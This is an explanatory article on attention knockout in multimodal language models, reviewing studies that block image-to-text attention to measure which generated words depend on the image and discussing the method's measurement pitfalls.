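# Measuring which generated words depend on the image by blocking information flow in multimodal language models

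## How a multimodal model writes a word, and what it means for the word to depend on the image

A multimodal language model takes an image and some text as input and writes text in reply, one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. Given a photograph of a London street, it might write the caption "a red double-decker bus". The word "red" depends on the image, since nothing in a request for a caption indicates a colour. It is less clear whether "bus" does, because "double-decker" is rarely followed by any other word in English, and a model trained on a lot of English would probably write "bus" there even if its access to the image were cut off.

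Researchers can test whether a generated word depends on the image by blocking the connections that carry information from the image to the text, then comparing the word's probability with and without the block. They call this attention knockout. The results are easy to misread without knowing fairly precisely what the block cuts off, so this section first explains how the model generates a word.

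### From pixels to image tokens

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For text, it has a table with one vector per token in the vocabulary. Pictures have no such table, so designers put an image encoder in front of the language model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for text. The converted vectors are the image tokens.

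*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the connection with a single matrix in LLaVA, an open model that much later research builds on. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the input size to 336 by 336 pixels. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, so every picture becomes 24 rows of 24 image tokens, or 576 in total. In Qwen2.5-VL, the number of image tokens depends on the picture's size. The model also starts from 14-pixel patches but merges each group of four neighbours into one token (Alibaba's Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels yields 1,200 tokens.

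The word "token" is used loosely for these image vectors, since, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out, they do not correspond to entries in the vocabulary. Each image token also holds information from outside its own patch, because patches exchange information freely inside the encoder. For example, the token over a patch of sky can carry information about the bus below it. Cutting off only the tokens that lie over the bus may therefore still leave the model with some information about the bus.

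### How attention moves information

Each token, image or text, occupies a position in the input, and the model passes one vector per position through a stack of layers (28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL). Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward network and attention. The feed-forward network processes every position separately. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that positions communicate only through attention. Knockout relies on this fact, since it means an experimenter can block the flow of information between positions by blocking attention.

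Attention works as follows. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, all vectors. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the querying position takes in:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Apart from $M$, this formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design all these models use. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax replaces each score $s$ with $e^s$ and divides it by the sum of these exponentials across the row, which gives weights that sum to 1. Each row of the output is then an average of the values, using that row's weights. Each layer runs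 several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The mask $M$ is a table of zeros and minus infinities. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, an entry of minus infinity gives its connection a weight of exactly zero. Language models ordinarily use the mask only to stop a position from reading text that comes after it, so the entry for reader $p$ and source $q$ is 0 when $q \le p$ and minus infinity otherwise. In knockout, the experimenter chooses additional entries to set to minus infinity.

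An example input has three positions: an image token, the word "describe" from the request, and "a", the first word of the caption. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "a". In this example, that position's scores for the three positions are 2, 1 and 0.

| Read by the last position | Image token | "describe" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
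| Weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score with the image blocked | −∞ | 1 | 0 |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 0 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Weight with the image blocked | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The image's weight goes to zero. The other two weights triple, because the weights still have to sum to 1, and they keep their proportion to each other. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the general rule that a minus infinity inside the softmax has the same effect as setting the weight to zero afterwards and dividing the remaining weights by their sum. Some papers leave that division out of their notation. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026), for example, writes the block as a weight of zero. Taken literally, this would leave the weights in the example summing to 0.33 and make the output much weaker.

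Blocking the image removes its information and also increases the weight the model gives to everything else. If a word's probability then changes, either effect may be the cause.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary token (151,646 in Qwen2.5-VL). Another softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The position that holds "double-decker" predicts "bus", so to block the image for "bus" an experimenter has to change the information that reaches the position of "double-decker" rather than the position of "bus".

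### One sequence or separate layers

LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL put image and text tokens in a single sequence, which the language model's own attention layers process. Text tokens can attend to an image that comes before them, but the image tokens cannot attend to the text that follows. In Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision, the text sequence contains no image tokens. Instead, the model has cross-attention layers between its ordinary layers, where the text positions supply the queries and the image supplies the keys and values. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the research models that preceded the release. They have one cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, and the language model's weights are kept frozen so that adding vision does not change its text-only performance. The model card for the released version, on NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct* page, also describes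 a separately trained adapter made of cross-attention layers.

*FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) applies knockout to all three models by writing minus infinity into whichever mask governs the connection, but the operation works slightly differently in the two designs. In a single sequence, image and text share a total weight of 1, so blocking the image moves its share to the text, as in the table. In a cross-attention layer, the image tokens share that weight only among themselves. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) notes that every word, even "a" or "the", must therefore distribute a full weight of 1 over the image. If the block covers all the image tokens, no weights remain to scale up, so the formula divides zero by zero and the programmer has to decide what the layer returns, with nothing being the natural choice. These differences are a reason for caution when comparing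 effect sizes between Llama 3.2-Vision and LLaVA.

### Scoring the same words again

After blocking a connection, the experimenter can either let the altered model write a new answer or keep the original answer and measure the probability the altered model gives each token in that answer. The second method is called fixed-prefix scoring. The prefix is the part of the answer that precedes the token being scored.

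The arithmetic is the same as in training. To train LLaVA, Liu and colleagues computed the probability of a given answer of $L$ tokens as a product, with each token $x_i$ conditioned on the image, the request and the answer up to that point:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image, request})=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid\text{image, request},\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The experimenter feeds the finished caption into the model instead of sampling new text, and reads off the probability of the actual next token at each position. A single pass scores every word because no position can read later text. A second pass with the block in place gives the probabilities to compare with the first.

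The table below gives invented numbers for the caption, with every connection from image to text cut. It treats "double-decker" as one token, though a real model would break it into several. The last column is the relative probability change, which is the probability after blocking minus the probability before, divided by the probability before.

| Word | Image available | Image blocked | Relative change |
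|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.54 | −10% |
| red | 0.20 | 0.01 | −95% |
| double-decker | 0.50 | 0.02 | −96% |
| bus | 0.97 | 0.95 | −2% |

### Two questions about one bus

Based on these numbers, "bus" hardly needs the image once "a red double-decker" is in the prefix. The model's language prior, meaning what it would predict from text alone, is enough. Fixed-prefix scoring measures how much a word depends on the image given the prefix.

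The 2% is almost no help in judging whether the model would have written "bus" at all without the image, because that concerns how the whole answer depends on the image. The blocked model is given "a red double-decker", and those words are there only because the original model had the picture. On its own, the blocked model would most likely have chosen a different second word and never reached a point where "bus" was the obvious next token. Multiplying the probabilities down each column gives a sense of the gap. The probability of the whole caption falls from about 0.06 to about 0.0001, a factor of more than 500. Nearly all of that fall comes from "red" and "double-decker", so the image had already determined the vehicle before the model reached the noun.

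Even the product is an incomplete measure, because it is the probability of one exact caption, and the blocked model might have mentioned a bus in a different one, such as "a city bus at a stop". Measuring how often it would do so requires letting it generate text. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) have the blocked model write a new description, then compare the objects it names with those in the original. Saporita and colleagues score the original tokens instead. Both groups block attention from the image, but they measure different things, so their findings are not directly comparable.

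### Why attention weights do not settle it

Checking how much attention each word puts on the image would be simpler than blocking information flow, since the model computes attention weights anyway. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) plots these weights over the course of step-by-step answers on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then declines, while attention to the text generated so far keeps rising. The paper interprets the early window as the period when the answer depends strongly on the image. That may well be true, but the curves can't establish it, partly because the weights always sum to 1 and the generated text keeps getting longer. Some rise in the text's share would therefore be unsurprising whatever information the model was using.

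A large attention weight can also mean little, because it shows where a position reads, and the value read there may contribute almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model, gives about 0.3 of its attention to the first placeholder token of the input, which has almost no content. *See What You Are Told* (2025) identifies irrelevant image tokens that also stand out in the attention map and share the internal signature of such placeholders. The most direct evidence comes from *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), where removing image tokens showed that many with high attention weights did not matter for the flow of information to the text.

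It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from low attention to the image tokens that a word doesn't depend on the image. Kaduri and colleagues measured attention in InternVL2-76B, a large open model, while it described photographs. The tokens of the request made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention, even though the request, "describe the image", contains no information about any particular image. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) offers an explanation: the text tokens absorb information from the image in the early layers, and later positions get it from those tokens. A word can then depend heavily on the image while putting very little attention weight on the image tokens.

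Attention weights cannot show whether the model would still have written "bus" without the image, because they only describe a run in which the model had the image.

Blocking produces that other run. The experimenter picks a word, finds the position that predicts it, and chooses which positions may no longer be read (the sources), by which others (the targets), and in which layers. Kaduri and colleagues write the block as a second mask, added to the ordinary one:

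$$M^{\text{ko}}[p,q]=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } q \text{ is a source and } p \text{ is a target}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model then scores the word again on the same prefix, and the experimenter compares the two probabilities. The choice of targets determines which routes from image to prediction the block closes. If the image tokens are the sources and the last position is the only target, the block closes the direct route but leaves open the indirect one through text positions that received image information earlier. To close both, the block has to cover every text position in every layer.

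## Blocking attention behind one-word answers (2023 to 2025)

Researchers first used attention knockout on text-only models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a text model completes a factual statement such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They borrowed the idea of knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does.

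They tested GPT-2 (2019, 48 layers) and GPT-J (2021, 28 layers), and for each model collected about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. They split each statement into its subject ("Beats Music") and the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"). Then they blocked the last position from attending to one group or the other in a window of neighbouring layers, nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. They moved this window through the model and recorded the relative change in the correct next token's probability at each step.

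Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%, and blocking the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first takes in the relation, then uses it to pick the right fact from the subject's positions. By that point, the early feed-forward networks have already added related facts to the subject's final token. That may not hold for every model, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more at that token than the feed-forward networks do.

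Two of their side results matter for the image experiments that followed. First, if the block covers only one layer, information can cross in the layers before it, which Geva and colleagues call leakage. In GPT-2, blocking the relation at one layer had no noticeable effect, and wider windows gave bigger drops. Second, blocking the opening token of the input lowered the probability substantially whatever the token was. When they left it readable, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, so part of the original 60% may have had little to do with facts about the subject.

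### From facts to photographs

Zhang and colleagues took the method to images using GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs whose answers are a single word or phrase. They chose six types of question:

| Task | Example | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed | 1,000 |
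| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right | 964 |
| Compare two objects | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color | 570 |
| Combine conditions | Are there either women or men that are running? | No | 991 |
| Locate an object | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left | 1,000 |

The experiments used four models: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, and an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA built on Llama 3. For each model, they included only the questions it answered correctly. The main results are for the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, and use a window of nine layers.

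Blocking the last position from reading the image tokens directly had almost no effect for five of the six question types and a slight effect for locating an object. Blocking it from reading the question had a larger effect in the middle layers, up to about 30% for choosing an attribute. The largest drops came from blocking the question positions from reading the image. The answer's probability fell by about 60% on average when the blocked window was in the lowest layers. It dropped again near layer 10, by about 21% on average for four of the types and by less for comparing objects and combining conditions.

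To explain the two drops, Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens using GQA's object boxes. Blocking the tokens outside the boxes of the objects in the question accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking those inside accounted for most of the second. They infer that general information about the picture reaches the question positions first, followed by details of the objects the question mentions, and that the combined result passes from there to the last position in the middle layers. They also applied the output matrix to the last position's vector at every layer. At about the point where that position receives the combined result, the probability of the lower-case answer word rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. The capitalised form overtook it in later layers.

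A simpler test supports this account. Zhang and colleagues deleted the image tokens from the final 20 layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, and its accuracy held up, as expected if the question positions already contained the image information needed to answer. A long context before a question also doesn't always produce the indirect route. When they gave the underlying text model detailed written captions instead of the picture, its last position took information directly from the captions in the lower layers.

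They also blocked the last position from attending to itself, saw almost no change, and concluded that the position held no crucial information of its own. This conclusion looks weaker, because each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so the position's own information passes through the layers even when attention is blocked.

### How far to trust the percentages

The drops occur in roughly the same layers across these tests, but their sizes differ. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues vary the window for the attribute questions. The table gives the approximate size of the largest drop, read from their plots.

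| Layers in the window | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position cannot read the question | 2% | 6% | 8% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Question cannot read the image | 20% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A statement such as "the question contributes 30%" therefore means little without the window. The result also depends on the model. On the same attribute questions, cutting the question off from the image causes a drop of only about 20% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, even though nine layers are a larger share of its 32. The Llama 3 model shows one drop, while the others show two. Zhang and colleagues still argue that it has two stages, because the tokens outside the objects matter earlier than those inside, but this evidence is weaker.

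The 70% drop also seems larger than losing the picture would explain. A model without access to the picture that picked wood or metal at random would give the right answer about half the probability on average, a drop of around 50%. The block probably does something besides hiding the picture. As described earlier, the remaining connections take over the image's attention weight, which could disrupt how the model processes the question. The blocked model may also have moved probability to words outside the two options.

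Relative probability change has further problems that come from the arithmetic. These are invented values:

| Before | After | Relative change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | −90% | −0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | −90% | −0.018 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −44% | −0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | +400% | +0.08 |

The first two rows have the same relative change, but in the first the word's probability fell from nearly one to nearly zero, while in the second the word was improbable even with the image. One-word experiments mostly avoid the second case because they keep only questions where the correct answer was the model's top choice. The problem is worse for longer answers, which contain many words that were improbable when the model wrote them.

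In the third row the probability falls by almost half, but the word may still be the top choice, so the model could give the same answer as before. The fourth row shows how averages can mislead. A drop can't go below −100% but a rise has no limit, so one word like this cancels out four words that lost their probability entirely. Zhang and colleagues found such a rise when they stopped the last position from attending to the wrong option in a question. The right option became more probable, presumably because the question had become easier. Reporting the probabilities before and after blocking, next to the percentage, would deal with most of these problems.

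### First or last sub-word

Each of these probabilities is for a single token, although some answers split into several tokens, called sub-words. Geva and colleagues scored only the first sub-word, so "Washington" might be scored as "Wash". Zhang and colleagues also score the first sub-word in their main results. In the supplement, they repeat all six question types on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 using the last sub-word instead, and the drops appear in the same layers.

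This check shows that, for these answers and this model, the pattern across layers does not depend on whether one scores the first or last sub-word of the answer. It is weaker evidence about words that split into several tokens. Answers such as "wood", "bed" and "left" are short and common, so a model will usually write each as one token. The first and last sub-words are then the same token, and the two tests have to agree. The supplement does not report how many answers had more than one token.

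When a word is split into tokens, blocking the image can affect its first and last tokens differently. Suppose a model writes "skateboard" as "skate" and "board". Blocking the image might cut the probability of "skate" from 0.80 to 0.20 but leave "board" at 0.97, because "skate" is already in the prefix. If the photograph could equally well have shown a skatepark, blocking might instead lower the probability of "board" and leave "skate" likely, because "skate" begins both words. Scoring only the first or only the last token would miss the dependence on the image in one of these cases. Scoring the whole word requires the probabilities of all its tokens, which researchers can combine into a length-normalised probability.

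Zhang and colleagues note that the Llama 3 model writes a line break before its answer, so a script that scores the first generated token would measure the line break instead of the answer.

### Questions that do not contain the answer

Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct route from the image to the last position, but that result depends partly on their questions. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a set of 100 questions such as "What is on the bench?" and began the answer with "It is a", so that the model only had to name the object. They then blocked the last position from reading the image tokens that covered the object and the tokens immediately around them. They measured the share of correct answers that stayed correct, so 1.00 means the block had no effect.

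| Image tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object and its surroundings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking attention from the last position to the object in every layer made a third of the correct answers wrong. In a second experiment on the same questions, Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens for the object and its surroundings with an average image token, which removes their content from every route at once, and about 87% of the correct answers became wrong. (The abstract's figure of over 70% also comes from replacing tokens, not from blocking attention.) The gap between a third and 87% roughly indicates how often information about the object could still get through other positions when attention was blocked. The estimate is rough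 because the questions were few and hand-picked, and because counting correct answers misses any drop in probability that leaves the same word most likely.

So the direct route mattered for naming an object and hardly at all for choosing between wood and metal. One explanation is that the wood-or-metal question contains the possible answers, and the model can match them against the picture there. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) tested both formats on one model, though with video. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model further on video and gave it eight frames of 144 tokens each. The questions came from TVBench, a multiple-choice test about events over time, such as whether a person is putting on a jacket or taking it off. Kim and colleagues blocked attention over a nine-layer window and measured the same relative probability change as Zhang and colleagues, on the first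 sub-word of the answer.

When the question included the options, information from the video collected at the tokens of the correct option and passed from there to the last position. Kim and colleagues then removed the options and had the model complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the". Without the options, information also passed directly from the video to the last position in the middle layers. This fits the explanation well. It also matters for longer answers, because a request to describe a picture contains none of the words of the description.

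Video adds a stage at the beginning, in which later frames attend to earlier ones. For the questions about opposite actions, blocking this attention in layers 6 to 10 lowered the answer's probability by 11% on average. Blocking the question's attention to the video had its largest effect, a drop of about 22%, in layers 11 to 15. The last position's attention to the question mattered after that, up to about layer 25. Kim and colleagues found a similar order in the other models they tried, but the effect sizes again differed. In VideoLLaMA3, which also has 7 billion parameters, blocking attention between frames in the first five layers lowered the answer's probability by 65%. The layer numbers and percentages in these image and video experiments come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, the newest from early 2025.

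Kim and colleagues also ran a test that most knockout studies leave out. Blocking a connection shows whether the model needs it when the others stay open, but not whether the connections with large effects are enough by themselves. To test this, they kept only those connections, in the layers where blocking had mattered, and blocked the rest, including the direct route from the video in every layer. This left 42% of all connections. Accuracy on TVBench went from 51.5% to 51.2%, whereas blocking the same number of connections at random reduced it to 40.1%. For multiple-choice questions, at least, this is better evidence of which connections matter than any individual drop in accuracy.

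Kim and colleagues' last experiment goes beyond one-word answers. The model described events in a video, for instance "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases", and they scored each verb with the earlier part of the answer as its prefix. For the first verb, information from the video came mainly through the question. For later verbs, it came increasingly through the words the model had already written, and both the question and the direct route from the video mattered less. Blocking only the question positions therefore misses a growing share of the image information as the answer gets longer.

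## Blocking the image while a model describes it (late 2024 to 2026)

A model asked to describe a photograph can generate a hundred words, and it predicts each one from a new last position. That position can attend to the image, the prompt and the answer so far. The earlier positions in the answer could also attend to the image, so image information can reach a late word by many more routes than it can reach a one-word answer.

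Kaduri and colleagues tested which of these connections a description depends on. They used InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, and 80 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. They blocked attention to the image in three ways. In each case, generated words could still attend to the prompt and to earlier generated words.

| Block | Prompt can read the image | Answer can read the image | How image information can still reach a word |
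|---|---|---|---|
| Image to answer | Yes | No | Prompt positions gather it, and answer positions read it from them |
| Image to prompt | No | Yes | Answer positions read it from the image, or from earlier answer positions |
| Image to both | No | No | It can't |

### Scoring a new description

Kaduri and colleagues had GPT-4 list the physical objects in the original description and in the blocked model's new one, ignoring colours and other attributes, and count the matches. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original. Recall is the share of the original's objects that the new description still mentions. The final score combines the two:

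$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If each description mentions five objects and they have three in common, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6.

Human raters checked GPT-4's lists for 20 of the images. Given a description and one object, they judged whether the description mentioned it, and GPT-4 agreed with them 95.7% of the time. The raters only saw objects that GPT-4 had listed, though, so the check could not reveal objects that GPT-4 had missed in both descriptions. One worked example in GPT-4's instructions also mistakenly counts a pair of horses as both missing and found. The example's score is still correct because the horses replace a bicycle that belonged on the list of matches.

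### What the descriptions lost

F1 was about 0.4 when the answer had no direct access to the image. It fell to zero when the prompt had none, even though every position in the answer still did. In the examples Kaduri and colleagues print, InternVL2 refuses to describe the picture when the prompt is blocked from it.

They found the same overall pattern in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but that model kept writing fluent descriptions. Their supplement includes three examples, shortened here, with the F1 in brackets.

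| Original description | Answer can't read the image | Prompt can't read the image |
|---|---|---|
| A man in military uniform looking at his phone, with other people and a bottle nearby | A man in military uniform with a backpack, in front of a building, with other people nearby (0.60) | A person in a tie (0) |
| Pigeons on a street, one of them on a piece of bread | Pigeons in a courtyard (0.67) | A person in a tie (0) |
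| A black cat in a bathroom sink, with a toilet and bottles nearby | A black and white cat on a chair (0.33) | A black and white cat on a table (0.28) |

In the middle column, the model still describes the main subject correctly but leaves out the phone, the bread and the sink. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt positions store a general description of the picture, while the answer gets finer details from the image tokens. To check the second claim, they collected the objects that disappeared under the image-to-answer block (231 for InternVL2) and marked each one's location in its photograph. While the unblocked model wrote the words for these objects, its attention picked out the right area in only a few middle layers. This fits their conclusion, although attention weights alone are weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier.

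The last column is harder to explain. InternVL2's result may be partly because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the final position of the prompt. Blocking the whole prompt also blocks the direct route from the image to that word, and an answer that begins as a refusal will probably continue as one. But this can't fully explain LLaVA-1.5's result. Its descriptions open with the stock phrase "The image features a", and the model predicts the next word from the position of "a", which belongs to the answer and could receive information directly from the image. The model still described a person in a tie when the photograph showed pigeons.

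So direct access to the image was not enough for LLaVA-1.5 to name the main subject. Maybe the answer positions can use the image tokens only when the prompt positions already hold the gist of the picture. Or the block may damage the prompt's vectors in other ways, since the remaining connections take over the image's attention weight. An F1 of zero is consistent with both explanations. However, the model did name the cat with the prompt blocked. Some information may have reached the answer positions directly, or the model may have guessed a common subject, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

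### Which layers the answer needs

The direct connections matter mainly in the middle of the model. When Kaduri and colleagues let InternVL2's answer read the image only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the total, F1 recovered to about 0.75 to 0.81. Blocking attention from layer 40 onwards made hardly any difference. For LLaVA-1.5, they found that layers 4 to 20 carried most of the information, which is about half of its 32 layers. (The caption to their LLaVA examples gives the range as 20 to 40, presumably copied from InternVL2, as the smaller model doesn't have 40 layers.)

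### Why blocking one route can understate dependence

In a description, the indirect route runs through both the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The image-to-answer block therefore closes the direct route and part of the indirect one.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for both routes with a different method, causal patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors with vectors from another run. In their direct route, the visual information stays in the image tokens until it moves to the final token in later layers. In the other, it passes through text tokens first.

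If a word can get what it needs by either route, blocking one of them may have no effect at all. These are invented probabilities for the word "phone":

| Route blocked | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Indirect | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, blocking either route alone suggests that "phone" doesn't depend on the image, yet blocking both lowers its probability by 89%. In the last column, blocking either route alone causes the whole drop, so adding the two drops would count the same loss twice. Kaduri and colleagues' averages look more like the last column. F1 fell by about 0.6 with one route blocked and by 1.0 with the other, which adds up to more than the largest possible drop. These numbers therefore can't be used to calculate what share of the description came by each route.

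### Which prompt positions pick up the image

Kaduri and colleagues blocked the prompt positions as a group. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* tests them one at a time, but on a simpler task. Ten models had to name the main object in a photograph in one word, using 200 COCO images for which the models answered correctly.

The researchers replaced the image tokens' keys and values with averages taken over 100 photographs, rather than setting any attention scores to minus infinity. The image tokens then supply the same content whatever the picture shows, but they still receive some attention, so the other positions don't take over all of their weight.

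They first looked for the attention heads that carry image information. The score $\pi$ in these tests is the answer's logit, its value before the final softmax, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with the image blocked in every head scores 0. When they blocked heads one at a time in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score in 80% of cases, probably because other heads can compensate. They then blocked a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times per image, and estimated each head's contribution by linear regression.

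Next they kept only the most important heads, as few as possible while keeping the score above 0.8, and stopped one prompt position $i$ at a time from reading the image:

$$\Delta_i=1-\frac{\pi_{\text{with position } i \text{ blocked}}}{\pi_{\text{with no position blocked}}}$$

A position counted as important if $\Delta_i$ was above 0.05. The few that passed were in the marker that opens the model's turn and in the punctuation mark after it, from which the model predicts its answer. The words of the question received no significant image information.

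A threshold like this could miss many small effects. If 15 of the prompt's roughly 20 tokens each had an effect of 0.04, none would count, although together they might matter a lot. To check whether the important positions were sufficient, the researchers let only those positions read the image and measured how much of the score remained. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 kept 98%, while InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B kept the least, at 82%. In all four model families, the largest model kept the smallest share. These percentages are relative to a model already reduced to its most important heads. In the worst case, the positions therefore preserve about two-thirds of the intact model's score (0.82 × 0.8), so some image information must travel through other heads and positions.

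This helps explain why two-thirds of the correct answers stayed correct when Neo and colleagues, in earlier work, blocked only the last position from reading an object. Information about the object could still have reached that position through other positions, such as the turn marker just before it.

It also complicates Kaduri and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt stores a general description of the picture. If their block covered the turn marker as well as the words of the request, the marker may have stored much of that description. But naming one object is a much smaller task than describing a whole scene, and the positions that matter for the first word may not matter fifty words later.

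### Longer answers and an early cut

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) kept the image tokens up to a chosen layer and deleted them from all later ones, so every text position could attend to the image only in the layers before the cut. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models on the same pictures with three kinds of output: a single token for a multiple-choice answer, the option's label together with its text, and a caption.

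All three got worse as the cut moved earlier. Single-token answers declined least, and answers that included the option's text declined more. Caption similarity fell sharply when the cut came in the first layers, and came close to the full model's only when the image tokens remained until late in the network. Ghosh and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving values, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

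Length alone would produce some of this difference. If each token has a 95% chance of staying the same after a cut, a ten-token answer stays completely unchanged only about 60% of the time, even though its tokens depend no more on the image than the token in a one-token answer. Ghosh and colleagues also used different measures, scoring the two kinds of short answer by exact match and the captions mainly by semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of the sentences.

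Kaduri and colleagues found that InternVL2 hardly needed image tokens after layer 40 of 80, which also seems to conflict with the finding that captions need them until late layers. Both findings may be right, because the two studies used different models and a list of objects can stay the same while the wording changes.

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the image tokens in later layers with versions of the same tokens from earlier layers. The captions hardly changed, with a similarity of about 1.0. The later layers therefore do little useful processing of the image tokens, but the model still needs access to them to write a caption. The researchers then trained truncated models to reproduce the full model's outputs. This restored much of the similarity for captions at most cut layers, though less for questions about charts. Part of the original loss must therefore have come from running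 the model in a way it had not been trained for, rather than from missing information. Attention knockout carries the same risk, because researchers normally apply it without retraining.

Ghosh and colleagues also had two 7-billion-parameter models write longer answers in four parts: a summary of the problem, a caption, some reasoning and a conclusion. They compared the first three parts with the full model's versions. The caption changed most, followed by the reasoning and then the summary. Writing out the reasoning didn't make up for the lost layers, since with an early cut the models were more accurate when they answered directly.

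### The word that changed

Even a score for each part of an answer doesn't show which words changed because of the missing image. Kaduri and colleagues' score does not fall when "a black cat" becomes "a black and white cat", because GPT-4 ignores colours. Other details may be lost because of an earlier change in the text. The original description has the man in uniform "standing outside and looking at his cell phone", while the blocked model puts him in front of a building. The phone may be missing because the model had no access to that detail, or because the sentence had already changed before that point. Fixed-prefix scoring, with the original words up to "looking at his" as the prefix, could separate these explanations, but "cell phone" is at least two tokens long.

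## Scoring words and answers made of several tokens

If "cell phone" is two tokens long, blocking the image gives two probability changes, which the experimenter has to combine into one score for the word. A step-by-step answer about a chart can give more than a hundred changes. Saporita and colleagues designed FG-TRACER to score long answers, then used the same formula for single words. The formula makes the results for long answers easier to read but loses some detail. For single words, it has a bias that depends on the number of tokens in the word.

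### Four blocks and one percentage

Saporita and colleagues block four kinds of connection, one at a time.

| Block | Effect |
|---|---|
| Image to last | The last position can't read the image |
| Text to last | The last position can't read the earlier text |
| Last to last | The last position can't read itself |
| Image to text | Text positions other than the last can't read the image |

The first block closes the direct route, and the fourth closes the first step of the indirect route. Each block covers a window of nine layers that slides through the model.

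In a long answer, the last position changes with every token. In "a red double-decker bus", "red" is the last position when the model predicts "double-decker", but an earlier text position when it predicts "bus". A single pass must either allow or block attention from "red" to the image in a given layer, so it can't treat "red" as both. An exact version of these blocks therefore needs a separate pass for each token, rather than one extra pass for the whole answer.

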